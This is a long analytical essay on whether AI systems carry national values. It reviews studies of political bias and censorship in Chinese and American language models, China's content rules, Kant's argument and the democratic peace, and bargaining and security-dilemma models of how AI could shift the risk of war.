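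GPT-3.5 is old, but Messing, one of the co-authors, repeated the main tests on current models in 2026 and got similar results. Each model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. In his comparison of nine models, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

This probably explains why all of Guey and colleagues' models moved towards China in Mandarin. An American model learns about Chinese politics in Chinese partly from text that the Chinese government wrote, so on some subjects and in some languages, an American company's model may repeat the position of its country's main rival. This conflicts with Premise 2, which is that a nation's AI absorbs that nation's values.

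State media can also affect an AI system's answers after training, because many systems look up web pages and cite them. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) compares citations of news outlets across several such systems. When users asked in a country's own language, 16.7% of the citations of that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English.

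Developers can resist this influence by filtering the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, describes removing Russian state propaganda. One reason was a network of more than 190 websites, exposed by a French government agency in 2024, that spread pro-Russian material in several languages. Another was that Russian law punishes people who contradict the state on certain topics, such as gay rights, so what remains online in Russian gives a misleading idea of what Russians think. The filter is itself a political choice, and it shows that even the values a model picks up from text depend partly on which text its developers include.

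### Bias from post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that most of the bias enters after pre-training. They compared seven pairs of open models, each made up of a base model, which had only been pre-trained, and the chat model the same developer made from it by post-training. Three pairs came from Western companies (Meta, Google and Mistral) and four from Chinese ones.

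The models read short accounts of clashes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters a neighbour's airspace, and the neighbour shoots it down, killing the crew. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably or, in another version, less justifiably. Bladon and Bent put many pairs of countries into the same stories and swapped their roles, so that a tendency to blame intruders could not by itself make a model score as pro-China.

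They measured how much probability a model gave to each answer and expressed it in log-odds. On this scale 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of China and +3 means about 20 to 1. In English, the four Chinese pairs scored as follows:

| Model | Developer | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
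| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen went from roughly neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. It also preferred an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, to one called Bretherland. All three Western models moved against China in post-training, so in six of the seven pairs the shift was in the direction expected from the developer's home country.

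Six out of seven is weaker evidence than it sounds, because seven tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven one time in eight. Qwen was the only Chinese model that became clearly pro-China, and Yi moved the wrong way. All the models were small, and GLM's "base" version behaved so oddly that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already been through some post-training.

The size of Qwen's bias also depends on how researchers test it, so no single number seems to capture how pro-China a model is. Telling the model to be neutral cut the bias by more than half on the question of who had acted more justifiably. When the researchers let it write a sentence or two of reasons first, its final choices were almost even. Buyl and colleagues had tested a larger version of Qwen 2.5 in Chinese and found it among the less pro-China of the Chinese models.

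The comparison of base and chat models appears to contradict Waight and colleagues, who traced bias to the training text, but the two teams asked about different subjects. Bladon and Bent deliberately kept Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which the Chinese government has most to say out of their stories. Waight and colleagues asked about Chinese leaders and institutions, which state media write about, and the effect of their scripted articles persisted through the post-training that followed. Training text may therefore give a model the official account of China's own politics, while post-training has more influence on which side it takes in an unfamiliar dispute. If so, the title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* is too strong.

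Bladon and Bent cannot tell whether Alibaba intended the change. Post-training aimed at something else, such as reducing offensive answers, could also shift a model's view of countries. But Chinese developers have an obvious reason to shape political answers on purpose, since the law requires them to.

### China's content rules

Since August 2023, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve ideals that includes harmony, equality and patriotism. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 gives developers the more definite guidance they need.

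The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks that developers must look for. The first group is violations of the core socialist values. These include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, along with content that many countries restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism.

Before pre-training, the standard requires a developer to check samples from each source of text and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The developer must then filter the remaining text. For post-training, the standard suggests fine-tuning the model on examples that human workers have labelled for safety. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The test bank must contain at least 2,000 questions and be updated monthly.

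On paper, a model must discuss politics in an acceptable way and cannot simply refuse, because its developer must also keep at least 500 questions that it should answer, covering China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The 31 risks also include discrimination by nationality, so the rules do not call for hostility to foreigners. CSET, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

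*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) looked for the effects of such rules by putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. Many of the questions concerned protests, dissidents and events that the government had censored on social media. Asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

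The difference does not seem to come mainly from the training text, even though decades of censorship have removed a great deal from the Chinese internet. If it did, the language of the question should have mattered more. The Chinese models refused somewhat less often in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap between countries also shrank on 30 topics that Chinese people can discuss more openly, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. The version of ChatGLM that refused least came out before the 2023 rules took effect, although its academic origins might explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu say that none of this proves the law caused the refusals, but the law seems the most likely explanation.

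More recent tests suggest that compliance is uneven. In Ozerov's *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited United Nations documentation. But *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (Jarvis AI, 2026) reports that the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and got balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time. Otherwise the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer.

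### A people's values or a state's line?

Chinese models do not reflect the values of the public and the government equally, although Premise 2 groups "the people and government" together as if their values were the same. The models did not resemble the public on general morals, where Haslett and colleagues had thousands of Chinese people's answers to compare. On subjects the government censors, the models followed the government or gave no answer.

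The content rules make this combination unsurprising. The standard's list of risks does not include views on whether divorce or euthanasia is justifiable, so a developer has no legal reason to correct an American-sounding answer about them. But a company could lose its licence to operate over an answer that supports Taiwanese independence. Developers everywhere also train on much of the same English text, which would make their systems' general moral views more alike.

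Waight and colleagues' results also point to the state as the source. If models picked up ordinary Chinese people's opinions, random Chinese web pages should have worked about as well as government scripts, but they did not. The pattern across 37 countries also fits, since it follows press freedom. Where criticism is dangerous, the text that reaches a training set is poor evidence of what people believe, though they may sincerely admire their governments.

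On Taiwan, it is harder to tell whether a model reflects the Chinese public or the government, because many Chinese people may agree with their government that the island belongs to China. A pro-Beijing model would then reflect both. Guey and colleagues did not compare the models with Chinese opinion polls. A good test would use questions on which the public and the government disagree, but honest polling on such questions is difficult in China.

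The United States has no comparable law that tells developers which position to take on Taiwan. The differences between Gemini and Grok look more like differences between companies, and neither company represents the American public. A more accurate premise 2 would be that models follow a government's line on subjects it polices, and otherwise reflect a mixture of mostly Western text and their developer's choices. That makes "human values" a misleading name for what AI amplifies. On China's most dangerous disputes, Chinese models would amplify the values of a small number of officials.

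### From chatbots to military systems

All of these researchers tested models that the public can use or download. Armed forces may use something different, such as target-finding software that doesn't generate opinions on issues like Taiwan. A government that wants a language model can post-train an open one itself or give it different instructions. Qwen's jump from −0.15 to +2.91 suggests how much post-training can change a model.

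Taking a position on a dispute is also different from deciding whether to use force. A model whose answers favor China's claim to Taiwan might still advise against an invasion. Researchers study those decisions separately, by placing models in simulated crises.

China's content rules are also weak evidence of what its government uses internally. The *Interim Measures* exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese military research institute could therefore build a model that discusses Taiwan frankly. It would have good reason to, because crisis planners need to know what Taiwanese voters want and what Washington is likely to do, even if the answers contradict the official line.

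But if the institute adapts a public model to save time and money, the adapted model may keep the censorship. Suppose an official asks it whether people in Taiwan would resist an invasion, and it has learned from state media that most of them long for reunification. The official would mistake the government's own propaganda for intelligence, and might start a war expecting it to be short.

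## Whether a population's values reach the decision to fight

An official who mistakes propaganda for intelligence may start a war the public never wanted. When a population and its government disagree, AI gives more power to whichever controls it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies answer to the government, so military AI would help carry out the population's wishes only if the population can make its government follow them.

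### Kant's argument

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *On Perpetual Peace* (1795), gave the classic reason to expect that a population's values can influence the decision to fight. He argued that if citizens must consent to a war, they will think hard about it, because they would have to fight in it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry a debt that would make even peace bitter. But a ruler who owns the state gives up none of his banquets, hunts or palaces, so he can go to war for petty reasons, "as if it were a sort of pleasant outing", and leave the diplomats to find a justification.

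For a population's values to reach the decision to fight, citizens must both bear the burden of war and have a say in whether it happens. Conscripts under an absolute monarch bear the burden without having a say. When an elected government hires foreign mercenaries, voters have a say but bear less of the burden.

To prevent war, Kant wanted states to have "republican" governments, which represent their citizens and separate the power to make laws from the power to carry them out. Most modern democracies come close to that, though Kant used the word "democracy" for direct rule by everyone, which he considered a kind of despotism. He also wanted free states to join a federation, because neighbours with no law over them can never be sure of one another. His theory therefore includes a structural cause, the lack of law between states, as well as the character of each state.

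Kant knew that governments could fight wars without asking much of their citizens. He wanted to forbid borrowing for war, because England's system of credit had created a war fund larger than the resources of all other states combined. He also wanted to abolish standing armies, partly because they alarm neighbouring states and partly because a state that pays men to kill or be killed is using them as machines.

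### Wars between democracies

The main evidence for Kant's view is the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely or never go to war with each other. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a review from Stanford University, traces the modern research to Dean Babst, who in 1964 checked a list of 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941. He found none between two independent countries with elected governments.

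The democratic peace is a finding about pairs of countries. Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali examined individual countries in 1989 and found that democracies were no less likely than other states to start or join disputes. Democracies often began conflicts with non-democracies. The democratic peace therefore gives no direct reason to expect peace between the United States and China.

Critics have also doubted that democracy explains the pattern. One reason is that there were few democracies for much of Babst's period, so the absence of wars between them could be chance. If only 1% of the pairs of countries that might have fought were pairs of democracies, and each war involved one pair picked at random, the chance of finding no democratic pair in 116 wars would be 0.99¹¹⁶, or about 31%. If the share was 5%, the chance would fall to about 0.3%, and Babst's result would be much harder to explain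 as chance.

There have been many more democracies since 1945, but for decades many of them had a common enemy in the Soviet Union. Ray's review *Does Democracy Cause Peace* concludes that the statistical evidence casts doubt on the objection that these shared interests kept the peace. Christopher Layne studied four older crises in which democracies came close to fighting, including two between Britain and the United States. In government records he found leaders weighing power and national interest, and very little sign of a belief that democracies should not fight each other. Four cases cannot show what usually happens, but they suggest that some of the peace had causes other than that belief.

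Another rival explanation is economic. Erik Gartzke argues that rich countries with open financial markets have less to gain from conquest and have other ways to settle disputes. Such countries are often democracies too, so it is hard to separate the effects of their economies from those of democracy.

Kosuke Imai and James Lo, in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021), calculated that a hidden cause could fully account for the peace between democracies only if it were at least 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs. Even if every pair of democracies had it, no more than about 2% of other pairs could. Trade and common enemies seem far more common than that among other pairs. By this measure, Imai and Lo say, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

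Their calculation deals with hidden common causes, but peace might also cause democracy, because countries at peace with their neighbours find it easier to become democratic. The review *Is Democracy a Cause of Peace?* considers this possibility and still concludes that democracy causes peace, at least between democracies. Hegre (2014), in *Democracy and Armed Conflict*, likewise found that the lower risk of conflict between democracies largely holds up against the objections.

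### Why democracies might not fight each other

Researchers agree much less about how democracy has this effect. One theory is that democracies settle disputes at home by compromise and extend the habit to other countries they regard as democratic. John Owen argues that perception matters more than institutions, and that Britain and the United States could fight in 1812 because the people involved did not see each other's countries as liberal democracies. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can explain away any war between democracies by saying that the two sides didn't see each other as democratic.

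Another theory is that a leader who threatens war in public and then backs down looks weak, and that voters may punish this at the next election. James Fearon called this penalty an "audience cost". Because elected leaders face a larger penalty for bluffing, other governments have more reason to believe their threats, and the two sides are more likely to settle before fighting starts.

The third theory, that voters hold their leaders back, is the closest to Kant's. Democracies are not peaceful towards everyone, so voters' dislike of the costs of war can't be the whole explanation. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks used experiments in American and British opinion polls to test whether voters are more reluctant to attack democracies. People were much less willing to support a military strike on a democracy than on an otherwise identical autocracy,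 mainly because they felt less threatened by the democracy and thought it more wrong to attack it. Expected costs and the risk of failure mattered less.

Brian Rathbun and two colleagues replied in 2025 that the word "democracy" makes Americans imagine a mostly white country, and that they are really reluctant to attack white people. Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, answered by splitting the effect of the word into two routes:

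total effect = α × β + γ,

where α is how much "democracy" makes people think a country is white, β is how much thinking so changes their support for war, and γ is everything else. If either α or β is zero, race explains nothing. Tomz and Weeks looked at what people in an earlier survey had written when asked to describe the country in the story, and found no mention of skin colour at all. In the critics' own experiments, people were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly non-white country. Tomz and Weeks are defending their earlier work here, but they did so largely with their opponents' data.

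A population's values can affect the decision to fight only if politicians pay attention to voters. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) described an imaginary crisis to members of the Israeli parliament and varied whether the public favoured using force. The members were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and thought that defying the public would seriously damage them politically. In a separate experiment, Israeli and American citizens choosing between candidates or parties cared about security policy as much as about economic policy. An imaginary crisis puts less pressure on a politician than a real one, but these results are fairly direct evidence that a population's values can affect the decision. They also mean that a public that wants war can push its leaders towards one.

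### If AI makes war cheaper for citizens

AI could weaken the restraint Kant described, in which citizens hesitate to approve a war because they would have to fight in it and fund it. Drones and autonomous vehicles can replace soldiers, so fewer families would fear losing a relative. If AI did much of the work in the economy, a government might tax a few companies that own data centres instead of millions of workers' wages. This second change would also reduce citizens' bargaining power. Citizens have that power when a government needs them to enlist, pay taxes and work in arms factories, because they could refuse.

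The reply is that soldiers and taxes are only part of the cost. An enemy can still bomb cities, cut off trade and attack power stations, and an enemy with AI may do this more effectively. Take a war that would bring the attacker's citizens gains worth 5 on an invented scale:

| Cost to the attacker's citizens | Without AI | With AI, against a weak country | With AI, against an equal |
|---|---|---|---|
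| Soldiers' lives | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Taxes and debt | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Damage at home | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 10 |

Citizens who weigh gains against costs would refuse the first war, accept the second and refuse the third. On these figures, AI removes the restraint on attacking weak countries but not on attacking equals. A war between the United States and China would belong in the last column if citizens foresee the damage. But a government that expects a quick victory, or wants people to expect one, will describe the war as if it belonged in the middle column.

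If Tomz and Weeks are right about voters' reasons, reducing the risk to a country's own troops should also do little harm to the peace between democracies. Someone who thinks it wrong to bomb a fellow democracy will probably still think so when no pilot is at risk. The danger would be greater between a democracy and an autocracy, because the democracy's voters feel more threatened by an autocracy and have fewer moral objections to attacking it.

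Leaders weigh different gains and risks than their populations do. A president or dictator may gain popularity, territory or emergency powers from a war, and is unlikely to be caught in the bombing. Fearon's bargaining theory of war mostly leaves such leaders out, because it treats each state as a single actor. Voters can remove a democratic leader after a disastrous war. A dictator's main risk is that soldiers, police or officials will turn against him, and AI systems that did their jobs would reduce that risk too. AI might therefore widen the gap between a leader's interests and the population's most in countries where that gap is already widest.

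### Decisions too fast for debate

Consent to a war takes time, because a legislature has to meet, and newspapers and opposition parties need a chance to question the government's case. *Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes how existing AI could become part of the decision to go to war. In automated self-defence, a system responds to an attack, or what it classifies as one, without waiting for a person. In one scenario from the collection of research, underwater drones start a war partly because one of them cannot interpret a warning shot. With decision-support systems, people still make the decision, but they rely on AI's predictions and recommendations.

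Automated self-defence is the clearer threat to Kant's argument, because a war that starts in seconds leaves no time for anyone to consent to it. But it would add to a problem that nuclear weapons already created. The American president can order their use without anyone else's approval, so the most destructive kind of war could start without Congress or voters having any say.

Most wars take longer to prepare, and in those wars the trouble is more likely to come from decision-support systems. A government going to war normally has to give reasons, which others can check afterwards, as a British inquiry did with the case for invading Iraq in 2003. Officials also keep records of meetings, which help investigators find out who was responsible. If the case for war depends on a system that nobody fully understands, ministers may be unable to explain their own decision. Erskine and Miller warn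 that AI could undermine this kind of accountability to citizens.

They admit that much of this is speculative, although they expect governments to adopt such systems soon. They also do not measure whether AI reduces the burden of war on citizens. A legislature could use AI too, to review the government's evidence faster than its members could alone, but only if the government lets them see it.

### American opinion and American AI policy

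AI policy, a closely related subject, offers a test of how well public opinion reaches government. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, found that about eight in ten American adults want the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report for the Associated Press that 64% of those polled said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow.

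Other polls support this result. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more but their opinion of it was getting worse, and that they were also concerned about its use by the military. In early summer, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats (71%), independents (59%) and Republicans (66%) thought AI was advancing too quickly.

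President Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI down, even though some leaders of the companies building the most advanced systems have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Two-thirds of Republicans also think AI is moving too fast, so he isn't simply following his own party's voters. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

Public opinion may still have an effect. People can think AI is developing too fast without wanting the government to stop it, and most people in the AP-NORC poll also thought it highly important to grow the economy. The poll also found that few Americans think either party is better at handling AI. This is another obstacle to public influence, because voters can punish a policy only if another candidate offers a different one. In the experiments with Israeli and American voters, the researchers provided that choice by giving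 the imaginary candidates different security policies.

Trump's stated reason is that China would gain an advantage. Only a little under half of Americans think it is extremely or very important for the government to compete with China on AI, so he gives the rivalry more weight than most of them do. If he is sincere, worry about what a rival will do has outweighed the public's wishes. A president who shared the public's unease about AI might feel the same pressure.

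### Companies that nobody elected

Companies, rather than governments, make some of the decisions that matter. In 2018 Google promised not to design AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, though it kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. By the end of 2024, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had made agreements with other companies to supply their models for American defence work. The companies made these decisions without asking voters or needing a minister to defend them in a legislature.

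A company's promise to stay out of war does not bind voters or ministers, and Google did not keep its own promise for long. Having peaceful developers might not be enough to make national AI systems peaceful, because a company can easily change its policy, particularly when there are defence contracts to win.

The companies gave moral reasons for the change. Google spoke of cooperation between companies and governments that "share core values", and Meta said that it was better for democracies if American models beat Chinese ones. Erskine and Miller suspect commercial motives. They point out that OpenAI and Google have also used the race with China to argue that they should be free to train on copyrighted work. Some of what voters and officials hear about the danger from China therefore comes from companies that sell the technology meant to counter it. The danger may still be real, since a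 company can profit from a true claim.

### Chinese opinion on the use of force

Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out, so their opinions may not affect the decision to fight. But like Western publics, they seem less willing to attack a democracy. In *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2018), Mark Bell and Kai Quek asked Chinese people about an unnamed country that was six months from having a nuclear bomb, and varied whether the country was a democracy. Their appendix reports that 32.9% favoured joining an attack on its nuclear sites if it was a democracy and 38.8% if it was not. Support was almost the same whether the country's trade with China was high (35.6%) or low (36.1%). If trade keeps the peace, it probably does not do so by changing what the public wants.

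The sample was roughly like the Chinese population, but with somewhat too few women and too many people from the north. People may also hide opinions that could get them into trouble. But the researchers assigned the versions of the story at random, and caution should affect answers to both versions in much the same way. The gap of about six points is therefore more reliable than the overall level of support. The gap may not apply to Taiwan, which many Chinese people might not think of as a foreign country.

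*How 'Democratic' is the Democratic Peace?*, a survey experiment in Brazil and China, casts doubt even on the gap. Brazilians were less willing to use force against a democracy, but Chinese respondents made no such distinction once the researchers accounted for whether the United Nations had approved the action. Bell and Quek's respondents may have assumed that the UN was less likely to approve an attack on a democracy.

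If the gap is real, the democratic peace is harder to explain by what voters want. Chinese and Western publics would then have similar scruples, and the difference would have to be whether governments must listen to them. This fits Kant's view that the ruler of a state without representation could ignore his subjects' fears. The Israeli politicians expected severe political punishment for defying public opinion, while China's leaders face no election in which voters could punish them. They may still worry about protests, but polls cannot measure how much.

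Chinese opinion seems to respond to the likely cost of a war. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* found that reading about the West's military response to Russia made people in China less supportive of an outright invasion of Taiwan, though it had a negligible effect on support for lesser forms of military pressure. News of economic sanctions made only a marginal difference. Kant expected this kind of reluctance from citizens who would bear the costs of a war, but the Chinese public would not make the decision to fight.

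Even if both governments followed public opinion closely, the result might not be peace. Parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, summarised on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, found that ordinary people in both countries reason in ways that fit the security dilemma. They also found that the common advice to consider the other side's point of view could backfire when people felt that the rival threatened their identity or goals.

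## How states that want peace can still go to war

North and South both want peace, and their AI systems have the same goal. If premise 4 of the value amplification argument is right, North's president doesn't need a weapon that could disable South's defences. But a government that wants peace may be content with what it has, as North and South are with their border, or it may want more and prefer to get it without fighting, as most governments do, since wars are expensive. Political scientists have explained how both kinds of government can end up at war.

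### The security dilemma

States that are content with what they have can still go to war because of the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The best-known account is Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Britain, for example, needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British objected that its only use was to attack them. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring the British any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but notes that in any quarrel the British navy could seize Germany's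 colonies and trade.

Even without this dilemma, people who want the same thing can fail to get it. Jervis uses Rousseau's story of a group of hunters. If they all stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will chase the rabbit. If he voices his doubts, the others have more reason to doubt him.

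A British army memorandum of 1903 used similar reasoning about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain and Russia both built one, Britain would spend a lot of money and be no better off. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building, and did not mention the possibility that neither country would build one.

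A government makes the dilemma worse when it assumes that its rivals know it is peaceful. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. On that view, any Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of Soviet aggression. It is just as dangerous to mistake an aggressor for someone with limited grievances that can be satisfied, as British leaders did with Hitler in the 1930s, partly because of their views about how the First World War had started.

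The severity of the security dilemma depends on technology and geography. If defending is easier than attacking, a state can make itself much safer while making its neighbours only slightly less safe. If it can buy weapons that are useful only for defence, it can protect itself without threatening anyone. In 1914 most decision makers thought that the attacker would have the advantage. Jervis suggests that if they had known how much trenches and machine guns would favour the defender, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

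Values also matter in Jervis's account. A state has less reason to arm against another with a similar culture and ideology, because losing to it would be less terrible than losing to one with very different values. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other increased its forces.

### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) objected that the security dilemma explains why states arm and distrust each other but not why they fight. Suppose one state's new weapons frighten its neighbour into planning an attack. The first state would presumably rather give up some weapons than face a war, so why don't the two make a deal? Fearon raised the same question about states that want more than they have. Whoever wins a war, both sides would have been better off agreeing to the same result beforehand and avoiding the losses from fighting.

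To see how much room there is for a deal, suppose A and B both want a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take the whole territory. Whoever wins, A would suffer losses worth a, and B losses worth b. On average, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B.

Now suppose that they divide the territory peacefully, with a share of x for A and 1 − x for B. A prefers this to war if x is greater than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + b. Both sides therefore do better than they would in a war whenever

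p − a < x < p + b.

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, so it exists as long as war costs something, however strong or weak the two sides are. In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100 by agreement, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each player ($50 − $20), so both would rather accept any split that gives each of them $31 to $69 than fight.

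The numbers a and b already reflect each state's values, because Fearon measures the cost of war relative to what a state could gain by it. If neither side cares much about the territory, or if both abhor killing, a and b are large and many deals are acceptable to both sides. But even two ruthless governments would both prefer some deals to war, unless they enjoy fighting for its own sake. Greed and ruthlessness alone therefore do not explain a war, because something must also have stopped the two sides from settling.

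States that want peace may still fight because they cannot divide what they are arguing about. Princes once bought, sold and partitioned land freely, and the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Fearon thinks that the rise of nationalism has made such trades harder, because leaders now have to answer for them at home. If so, the obstacle lies more in people's values than in the land itself, and Taiwan may be a present-day example. Powell (2006) replied in *War as a Commitment Problem* that states can still make a deal over a prize they cannot divide. Two countries with equal chances of winning a war could toss a coin for the prize and have the same odds without the deaths, but nobody could make the loser hand it over.

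### Bluffs and secrets

Governments keep secret how strong they are and how much they would sacrifice to win. Suppose states A and B are equally likely to win a war that would cost A 0.1. A thinks the war is equally likely to cost B 0.1 or 0.4. By the formula for the bargaining range, a stubborn B, whose cost is 0.1, will let A have up to 0.6, and a reluctant B, whose cost is 0.4, will let A have up to 0.9.

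If A demands 0.6, it will certainly get it. If it demands 0.9, it has a 50% chance of getting it and a 50% chance of a war worth 0.4 to A, for an average of 0.65. A therefore does better on average with the larger demand, even though it risks a war that neither side wanted. If the damage to A from war were greater than 0.2, the safer demand would be better, so a government that minds war more will take fewer risks of this kind.

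B cannot solve the problem by telling A how stubborn it is, because a B that was reluctant to fight would say the same thing to get a better deal. Fearon proves that, in a model like this one, statements that carry no penalty for the state making them do not change the risk of war. Mobilising troops or signing an alliance is more convincing, because a government that was only bluffing would hesitate to do it, but these steps can themselves cause a war.

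On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. This was true, but German leaders had reason to doubt it. Three days earlier their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg, meanwhile, concealed how strongly Germany supported Austria because he did not want his country to look like the aggressor. The British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a firm warning until late in the crisis.

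States also hide their strength. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. They were willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, and a better-informed Russia might have offered more. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about their army, and Japan would have spoiled its plan of attack by explaining it.

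Secrets do not explain every war. Powell argues that if they did, governments would become less likely to fight as they learned about each other. Yet Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Secrets also do not easily explain long civil wars, because after a few years each side knows how well the other fights. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years.

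### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Fearon illustrates this commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight face to face. Neither can rely on an agreement to leave each other alone, because there is no sheriff to enforce it.

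States that want peace can still go to war when whoever attacks first gains a large advantage. Suppose that A and B are disputing something worth 1. Each has a 70% chance of winning it if they attack first and a 30% chance if they wait, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. A surprise attack is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to either side. A peaceful division would have to give each side at least 0.6, which adds up to more than 1. If each side would lose 0.25 by fighting, an attack would be worth only 0.45, and both would prefer an equal division. A war started to get in the first blow is called a pre-emptive war. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes a war on its own. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July.

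A shift in power causes a more common kind of commitment problem. A state starts a preventive war because it expects its rival to be stronger later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way.

Suppose that A is the stronger state today, but B is developing an AI system that will soon make it much stronger. The disputed territory is worth 1 in the present period and 1 in the next. A has a 75% chance of winning a war now, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of the territory's value, so war secures A an average of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 in each period. A gives later gains a weight of 0.9. War is therefore worth

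0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14.

B does not want this war and will make concessions to avoid it. The most it can give A now is the whole territory, which is worth 1. But once B's AI system is ready, B will be certain to win any war, so it can demand everything and leave A with nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.0 to A, which is less than the 1.14 that war is worth, so A attacks.

Both sides would do better than war with a deal that gave A the whole territory now and 0.2 of it later. A would get 1.18 instead of 1.14, and B would get 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) instead of the 0.38 it can expect from fighting. B would gladly promise this, but A knows that B will be strong enough to break the promise in the second period and that no court can stop it.

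Small changes in the example can restore peace:

| Situation | War now | Peace | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's AI leaves A nothing later | 1.14 | 1.00 | Attack |
| A can still command 0.3 later | 1.14 | 1.27 | Peace |
| B's AI leaves A nothing, but A minds war more (0.4 per period) | 0.76 | 1.00 | Peace |
| B's AI leaves A nothing, but A gives later gains a weight of only 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Peace |

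The first two situations differ only in how much power shifts. In both, A has the same values and no one can enforce a promise, but A attacks only when the shift is complete.

In the third situation, the shift is complete and A's chance of victory is still 75%. The only difference is that A minds the destruction of war more. The same chance of victory is therefore worth 0.4 per period to A instead of 0.6, and A keeps the peace. Values determine the outcome here, just as the size of the shift does in the second situation. But A's restraint lets B take everything in the second period.

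The last situation shows that values can have unexpected effects. A far-sighted government attacks because it is about to lose power, while one that dislikes war just as much but cares less about the future keeps the peace because the loss matters less to it.

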